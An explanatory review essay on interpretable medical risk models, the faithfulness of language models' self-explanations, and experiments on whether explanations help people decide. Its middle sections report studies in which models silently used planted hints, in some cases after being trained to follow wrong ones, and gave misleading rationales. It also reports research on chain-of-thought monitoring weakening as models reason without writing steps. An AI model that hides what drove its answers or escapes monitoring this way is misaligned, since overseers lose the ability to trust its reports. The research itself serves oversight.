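Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, built scorecards that predict deaths in intensive care. Rudin is one of the authors. They trained the scorecards on one American database, then tested them on another from independent medical centres, alongside scores that hospitals already use:

| Score | Measurements needed | AUC, first database | AUC, second database |
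|---|---|---|---|
| New scorecard | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| New scorecard | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| New scorecard | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | Not calculable | 0.873 |

Every score with results on both databases, including the older scores, did better on the second, so those patients were probably easier to rank. The new scorecards clearly still worked on the second database, but the study compared them with opaque models only on the first. A random forest with about a million parameters was the most accurate model on the first database, and the scorecards came close with at most 82 parameters.

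APACHE IVa had the highest AUC on the second database, but nobody could calculate its scores on the first, which lacked the diagnoses at admission. Hospitals can't use a published formula if they don't record its inputs. SAPS II ranked patients as well as the ten-measurement scorecard did, but only about half as many patients died as it predicted. The AUC doesn't measure this error, because it depends only on the order of the patients. For the 15-measurement scorecard, predicted and actual deaths were nearly equal.

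Several medical studies from 2025 and 2026 tested XGBoost and a simpler model on outside patients. *Development and external validation of a machine learning model* predicts deaths among intensive care patients with diabetic kidney disease. *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients* and *Machine Learning Models With Prognostic Implications for Predicting Gastrointestinal Bleeding* concern complications of surgery. *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance in adults* looks for people with diabetes whose two kidney function tests disagree widely. These are the AUCs on the outside patients:

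| Prediction | Simpler model | Its AUC | XGBoost AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death with diabetic kidney disease | Logistic regression | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| Heart failure after surgery | Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.92 |
| Bleeding after bypass surgery, China | Published score | 0.743 | 0.851 |
| Bleeding after bypass surgery, US | Published score | 0.646 | 0.781 |
| Disagreeing kidney tests | Basic clinical model | 0.661 | 0.806 |

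XGBoost performed better in four of the five comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The bleeding comparisons are unequal, though, because the researchers trained XGBoost for the task but did not adapt the score, which was designed for patients with stents. The first two rows are fairer, and XGBoost performed better in only one of them. The kidney disease result comes from only 260 patients, and its researchers still chose XGBoost because they thought it would lead to better treatment decisions. Logistic regression is also not the strongest readable model, so these results don't show how an EBM would have done.

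A model can rank patients by risk better than another model and still estimate their risk less accurately. In the study of kidney tests, XGBoost overestimated the risk for outside patients. Of these patients, 6.9% had the condition, compared with 18.3% of the patients it was trained on. Its average squared error was 0.144, worse than the basic model's 0.130.

Published scorecards can also perform badly in a new population, because weights that anyone can read may still be wrong for the new patients. In *Machine learning prediction of 1-year mortality in older patients with heart failure*, two existing scores had AUCs of only 0.60 and 0.61 among 9,620 patients, while an XGBoost model developed on the same group of patients reached 0.76.

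A model that works at one new hospital may still fail at the next. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses six groups of patients to show that a model may do well on outside data just because those patients have a similar mix of risks. The same caution applies to the heart attack models. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues used them unchanged on 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, the AUCs changed by at most 0.002, but this was a new year of the same survey in the same country.

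Billa and colleagues simulated larger changes, such as altering the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For predicting quantities, EBMs still ranked first, while single decision trees fell in the rankings even though they are among the easiest models to read.

### Images, language and Grote's conditional defence

Rudin's position is easiest to defend for tabular data. A short list of points cannot turn millions of pixels into a diagnosis, and a model that adds up points for single words will misread "no sign of cancer". Bektaş and Gönen, who endorse Rudin's position, concede that simple scoring systems may be too inaccurate for complex medical data.

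In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) conditionally defends readable models in medicine. He distinguishes a strong version of the idea, which would use only simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He thinks the strong version may not be feasible where neural networks excel, and prefers the moderate one.

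Grote's main example is a prototype model for mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the network learned to compare new lesions with typical edges. Its AUC was about 7 points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it's unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done, so the gap doesn't show how much performance was lost by making the model readable. He also describes BagNets, which score small patches of an image separately and add up the results. They come close to the best networks at naming objects in photographs, and a map of the patch scores accurately shows how each patch contributed to the final sum.

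Grote doubts that there is a sharp line between these models and post hoc explanations. He asks whether it matters if a map of important regions is built into a network's last layers or added afterwards. It matters in one way, because removing a built-in map changes the predictions and removing an added one doesn't. But the layers before the built-in map are still an ordinary neural network, so Rudin's guarantee of faithfulness covers only the last steps.

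Grote considers it an empirical question whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy, and a new opaque model could change the answer for any task. If a hospital has to choose, he would prefer a model that doctors understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across settings to one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. That preference is reasonable, but it assumes that readable models are steadier, which the results from outside patients don't consistently show.

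### Proxies that nobody recognises

People can understand how a rule works without recognising what it measures. Suppose a bank's scorecard gives 2 points to applicants who have lived at the same address for five years. This looks like a sign of stability, but in a country with many recent immigrants it may mostly separate them from everyone else. A regulator would need data on applicants to find out, because the scorecard doesn't show how the points are distributed across groups.

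In one such case, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's when they used one threshold for everyone. They saw that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking in the model, and they deleted every term that involved sex. On average, this reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to 4 but didn't close it, because men and women also differ on the remaining features. Editing the model and then adjusting the scores for each sex reduced the gap to 1 point. Using a separate threshold for each sex, without editing the model, did the same and worked equally well for XGBoost. Reading the model helped explain the gap, but the researchers didn't need to read it to find or fix the gap.

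Rudin would reply that people can at least find and debate such problems more easily in a readable model. That is plausible when someone knows what to look for. Rudin even claims that if the pneumonia detectors that learned to recognise hospitals had been readable, or just explained, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". This is too confident, since most people who were shown explanations of a defective dog-breed network, but given no warning, did not reject it. Grote adds that medical knowledge is incomplete, so doctors often can't tell whether a feature causes disease or is a coincidence, and he cites an experiment in which people struggled to spot glitches even in simple models.

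Rudin's more modest proposal holds up against these objections. Anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions would have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether choosing a readable model would lower AUC by 0.001, as in the heart attack survey, or by 0.06, as with heart failure after surgery.

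## Can language models' explanations of themselves be relied on?

For some tasks, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's written notes, no readable model is available. A language model can suggest a diagnosis and explain it in ordinary English. These self-explanations are the easiest kind to get, and users can ask follow-up questions about them, but they may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

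### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the network runs all the text so far through its layers and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A model can write out its reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before answering, or it can answer first and give its reasons when someone asks.

When a language model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can change it, much as notes on paper help a person with long division. Reasons written after the answer can't have changed it, but they may still be accurate if the network's internal activity holds information about what led to the answer.

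Neither kind of explanation has to match the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a patient's notes include a senior surgeon's remark that the operation should be safe. The model writes that the patient is young, has healthy kidneys and doesn't smoke, and concludes that the risk is low. These statements may all be true and may together justify the answer, but the surgeon's remark alone may have been enough to produce it. In that case, the model would also have answered "low" for a patient of 80. Training does little to prevent this. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, point out that current methods for training models to reason do not reward them for correct intermediate steps or for describing those steps openly.

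In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or putting errors into it. Models could still reach the correct answer, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). This suggests that they often didn't need the text, although a model may also have corrected an error without writing the correction down. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one way to guarantee a link between the reasoning and the answer, in which the model translates the question into program code and a computer runs it. The code then produces the answer, but nobody can see why the model wrote that particular code.

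### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test of whether written reasoning is faithful. They changed something in the prompt that shouldn't matter, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the change. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

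In April 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a similar test of two *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a more worrying class of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

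At these rates, a reader learns very little from an explanation that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint sways half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never when the hint had no effect. Of 200 answers, the hint sways 100, and the explanations for 75 of those don't mention it, nor do the explanations for the 100 answers it didn't sway. So 75 of the 175 explanations that don't mention the hint, or 43%, are wrong about what produced the answer. Reading one of them lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that the hint swayed the answer only from 50% to 43%.

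The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on harder maths and coding problems, where written reasoning should be more useful. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Another experiment rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about what increases cancer risk and a hint that the answer is fish. The model writes a long argument that fish causes cancer and doesn't mention the hint. A doctor who read the argument could see that it was bad but would have no way of knowing that it came from a hint.

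These tests used quiz questions with artificial hints, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to reason in writing. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though that comparison used only one kind of hint. Newer models also follow planted hints less often, so the test has fewer cases to measure.

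### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". They then collected ten responses to each question from each of 15 leading models.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

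A reader might accept either of these explanations alone, but together they suggest that something else produced the answers, such as a general tendency to answer no. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model tended to favour yes or no on that type of question, and it was less accurate on the version where the favoured answer was wrong.

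| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. Reasoning models generally did best, but longer reasoning wasn't always better. When the researchers raised Claude's reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, its rate went up slightly because it made up reasons for its answers to some questions it had previously declined to answer.

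Some of these contradictions may arise because reversing a question leads a model to recall different facts, such as another release date for the same film, which its reasoning then reports accurately. In the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, about half of the pairs involved changed facts alone, so this explanation remains possible for many of them. In another 18%, the model kept the same facts but changed its argument. The researchers also found signs of the leaning in the network's internal activity before the reasoning began.

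The test detects only unfaithfulness that leads to a contradiction, so the low rates for newer models don't show that their reasoning is almost always faithful. For example, a model that judged the length of rivers by how famous they are, but wrote about kilometres in its explanation, would answer both versions of the question consistently and pass.

The same researchers found correct answers that rested on invalid steps when models solved problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, saw that it failed, and wrote that after "careful examination" no solution existed for any n of 2 or more. The same model judged this step invalid in a separate conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for confirming a good one.

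### Explanations that help predict the model

Tests that look for failures can't measure how much useful information explanations contain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar one. If the explanation is that a patient's age decided the diagnosis, an observer should be better able to predict the model's diagnosis for an older but otherwise identical patient.

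They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets that covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a case and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs of cases. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

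gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have improved. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Out of 100 predictions, the observer now gets 22 wrong instead of 30. The gain is a net figure, so the explanations could have corrected 12 predictions and made four correct ones wrong.

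Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over the models, the gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on the diabetes dataset. Some models gained nothing on some datasets. No model could have reached 100%, partly because models don't always give the same answer twice. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

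A gain doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since any sensible account of a case might help an observer guess the answer to the next one. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
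| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their answers. But the advantage was small. Another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so the observer mostly learned how a competent model would reason about the case, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

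The explanations could also mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle but again spared the women.

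Most misleading explanations weren't about such sensitive matters. In the income data, changes in education and occupation were more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changes in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features.

### When people make the predictions

All the observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a general knowledge question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

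The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% (0.020/0.386) by Mayne and colleagues' formula. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Fluent reasons increased the participants' confidence far more than their accuracy, raising the average from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. One participant read that free school lunches go to eligible pupils and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils have a guaranteed lunch. A convincing detail that was irrelevant to the second answer misled other participants.

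Language models doing the same task improved much more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Their predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so the gains Mayne and colleagues measured may not carry over to people. The comparison is loose, though, because GPT-4 is an older model and the follow-up questions often depended on facts its explanations didn't mention.

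Hong and Roth also compared reasoning written before the answer with reasons given afterwards. Reasoning that comes first can shape the answer, but the two were about equally useful to the language models for predicting what the model would do next.

### Right on average, wrong about one applicant

An explanation can improve predictions on average and still be wrong in the cases that matter most. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess 1,000 loan applicants. For 950 of them, the decision depends on income and debts, and the explanation says so. For the other 50 it depends on their postcode, but the explanation again cites income and debts. An auditor tries to predict what the model would decide if an applicant's details were slightly different:

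| Applicants | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 950 assessed on income and debts | 665 | 760 |
| 50 assessed on postcode | 35 | 10 |
| **All 1,000** | **700** | **770** |

The gain is 0.07/0.30, or 23%, which is well within the range Mayne and colleagues found. But for the 50 applicants the bank may be treating unfairly, the auditor does much worse with the explanations than without them.

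The hint tests in effect study only those 50 applicants, because the researchers first select answers that depended on something the model shouldn't have used. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary cases, in which the important features are mostly ones a model would be expected to mention. A model can therefore leave out 75% of planted hints and still have explanations that predict its usual behaviour fairly well. A developer can learn something from these explanations about how a model generally assesses loans, but an applicant who suspects discrimination can't rely on the explanation in their letter. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

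### Models that need to write less down

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when a model can't do the task without it, because the model then has to do at least part of the work in the written steps. AI companies use chains of thought to supervise their models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that checking a model's reasoning could be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs, but also reports that researchers worry this advantage is fragile.

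Researchers can measure how much a model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately. They rate the difficulty of each question by how long people take to answer it. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, this time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could answer nearly everything in the test. At the earlier pace, going from three minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years, and reaching 40 would have taken almost four.

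The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar jump in December 2026. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved problems that would take at most about six minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

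Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same trend in November 2026 for models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers attributed it to network design, training methods and pressure to save computation, as well as to greater ability. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. Its work is easier for people to check, but it costs more to run. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent design change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning.

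This evidence weakens one argument for believing a model's written reasons, which is that the model needed to write them out to reach its answer. An older model may have needed written steps to reach a diagnosis that takes a doctor ten minutes to work out, but a newer one may not. A reader can't tell whether the newer model's text is the reasoning that produced the answer or merely accompanies it. The evidence doesn't show that written reasons have become less accurate, or that models leave things out deliberately.

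### Testing the stated reason

People can test a self-explanation the way they test an attribution, by editing the input and running the model again. In the example of the surgeon's remark, they could delete the remark from the notes and, separately, change the patient's age to 80. If the first edit changes the answer and the second doesn't, the explanation was wrong about both.

*Would this change your answer?* automates this kind of test for real conversations. An AI agent picks out an unexpected response, proposes causes and edits the prompt to test each one. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was shown a short piece of code that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses,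 which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

The same researchers tried to predict the effect of such edits without running them. Using three tools for interpreting a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but their output almost never indicated that one caused the other.

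Training models on the results of thousands of edits worked better. They became better at predicting whether a new edit would change their own answers, even in types of conversation they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. Training may therefore make a model's answer to "Would your answer change without the surgeon's remark?" more reliable than its answer to "Why did you say that?" But people would only think to ask the first question if they already suspected that the remark mattered.

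## Do people decide better when an AI explains its advice?

Doctors and fraud analysts with a queue of cases seldom have time to change an input and rerun the model. They see a prediction, perhaps with an explanation, and decide. To find out whether explanations improve these decisions, researchers have to give people tasks with known answers and count how many they get right, because tests of faithfulness don't measure how well people decide.

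### What to compare explanations with

Suppose radiologists diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 78% when they see a model's prediction, and 79% when they also see a heatmap explaining it. A company could truthfully advertise that its explainable system raises accuracy by 9 points, but 8 of those points would remain without the heatmap. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment needs a group with *AI-only support*, who see the same predictions without explanations.

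Some experiments don't test how people decide when they see a model's predictions without explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, gives the example of a 2018 trial in which five anaesthesiologists judged which surgical patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own. Since nobody used the predictions without SHAP, the trial can't show whether SHAP helped.

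### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers. It includes only studies that compared separate groups of people, because someone who does the same task twice may improve through practice. It excludes studies where people predicted the model's output instead of the right answer.

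To combine different tasks, Haag used a standardised effect:

d = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of d = 0.5 means a gain of 5 points. We can also convert d into the chance that a random person with explanations scores higher than a random person without them. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. When d is zero, the chance is 50%.

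| Explanations and predictions compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Person with explanations scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64 times in 100 |
| AI-only support, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52 to 53 times in 100 |
| AI-only support, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51 times in 100 |
| AI-only support, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 58 times in 100 |

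The first row covers 4,589 people and the second covers 7,706. Most of the benefit clearly comes from the predictions, but subtracting one row from the other doesn't give their exact effect because the rows draw on partly different studies.

Studies reported larger benefits when they had a higher risk of bias, for example because they dropped many participants or didn't describe how they assigned people to groups. When Haag removed the four studies at high risk, the effect of explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Even if the effect were 0.14, the top of the interval for the low-risk studies, a person with explanations would do better than someone without them only about 54 times in 100.

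A small average can hide large benefits in some studies and harm in others. Here, sampling error explained about half of the variation between results, and five unusual results accounted for most of the rest. Without those five, the results agreed fairly well, with an average effect of 0.10.

Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and differences this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.49). The estimates are too imprecise to show that the types are equally useful. The interval for counterfactuals, for example, runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Most of the studies used post hoc explanations, so the results provide little evidence about inherently interpretable models.

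Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report more of a difference between types of explanation in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better opinions of the system and better performance, while attributions were more clearly associated with better opinions than with better decisions. But they didn't combine the results into an average effect, and they call this research "methodologically fragile", so it is weak grounds for choosing one type over another.

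### People and models together

An organisation that can give its staff a model's predictions could sometimes let the model decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compares people who used AI with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

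People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions (−0.27). For creative work such as writing, people with AI did better than either alone (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. In one experiment, a model detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, while people who used the model reached 69%. With the same set-up, a different model identified birds with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and people who used the model reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when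 to trust the model.

Neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant difference to these results. This is consistent with Haag's finding but is weaker evidence, because it compares experiments that had explanations with other experiments that didn't, and the experiments also differed in many other ways.

A hospital may still have good reasons to keep a doctor in charge, including legal requirements and the need for someone to take responsibility. It should then expect a doctor using the model to make better decisions than a doctor alone, but not necessarily better than the model alone.

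### Experiments with professionals

Experts might benefit more from explanations than the average participant, because they can compare a model's reasons with what they know. Five experiments with professionals measured accuracy with AI-only support and with explanations:

| People and task | AI-only support | With explanations | Gain | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers, faulty circuit boards | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 points | 95.6% |
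| 113 radiologists, lung lesions | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 points | 82.2% |
| 116 clinicians, melanoma (2024) | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 points | 81% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma (2025) | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points | 86.5% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain tumours | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 points | 88.0% |

The first four rows give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that people got right. The scores for the two melanoma models working alone come from larger sets of images than the participants saw. The gains of 0.9 and 0.8 points were not statistically significant.

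Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In one, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to check 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a fault. Everyone saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap marking where the fault might be. Those with the heatmap found 93% of the faulty boards, compared with 82% for the others, and took no longer.

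The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. On the 43 clear X-rays, judging by the averages, a typical radiologist raised about 14 false alarms with AI-only support and about ten with heatmaps. This reduction would spare some patients an unnecessary scan.

These experiments are strong in several ways. The participants were professionals, the tasks resembled their work, and the researchers published their plans in advance. They left out eight of 56 workers and nine of 122 radiologists, mostly for not finishing in time, but the results held when they included such participants.

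However, nobody told the participants how accurate the models were. Factory workers without heatmaps scored 7 points lower than the model did alone, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often could have closed most of the gap. Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of correct predictions, compared with 93.5% for the others. Telling workers the model's accuracy might have had some of the same effect with much less effort. Following the model more often can't explain all of the heatmaps' benefit, though, since 73% of the workers who had them did better than the model.

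*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a more detailed kind of explanation. The system named signs of melanoma that dermatologists already use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and outlined them on the photograph. Clinicians first made diagnoses alone, with a balanced accuracy of 66.2%, then with the system's predictions, and finally with its explanations too. The predictions raised their accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The explanations raised their confidence by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but hardly changed their accuracy.

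The second experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a significant gain. The researchers suggest that the results differed because participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image, the model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident in.

These changes may have helped, but the results can be explained without them. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per person. Based on the reported P values, the 1.9-point difference between the two experiments' gains is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so both may have measured the same small benefit. In both experiments, participants saw each image with AI-only support before they saw it with explanations, so practice or a second look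 could account for part of the gain.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked neurosurgeons and surgical trainees to distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours on 25 MRI scans. The doctors answered for each scan, then could change their answer after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a heatmap meant to explain it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. With the heatmap, they gave one more correct answer in every 125.

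### Explanations from a language model

In the 2026 study with the largest apparent gain from written explanations, the groups that saw different explanations also saw different advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

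Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. But asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first diagnosis was right in 65% of cases, and the correct one was somewhere on the list in 80%. GPT-4 therefore got one more case in 20 right when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points.

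Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of better advice. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, reasoning still had an advantage. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, reasoning made no significant difference. The second analysis used fewer cases and excluded those where the advice might matter most, so it doesn't prove that reasoning is useless. A better experiment would give everyone the same diagnosis and show only some people the reasoning.

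A hospital with a particular model can still use this result to choose the format that leads to the most correct diagnoses. The result is weaker evidence that reading the model's reasons improves a doctor's judgement.

### Why some professionals gained more than others

The task probably explains some of the difference. A factory worker mainly needs to know where a fault is, and the heatmap marks a spot they can compare with a faultless board in seconds. A surgeon can often find a brain tumour without help, but needs to know which of its features suggest a particular grade. Jin and colleagues' heatmaps marked important regions but didn't name those features. Haag similarly suggests that an explanation's value depends on how well it fits the task, though the meta-analysis didn't test this.

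Expertise is a less convincing reason. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with untrained people recruited online, who gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps, nearly as much as the workers. The heatmaps may have helped mainly by showing people where to look, which doesn't require specialist knowledge. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians who regularly used a dermatoscope, a skin magnifier, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). In the 2025 experiment, the gain had almost no correlation with years of experience (−0.08).

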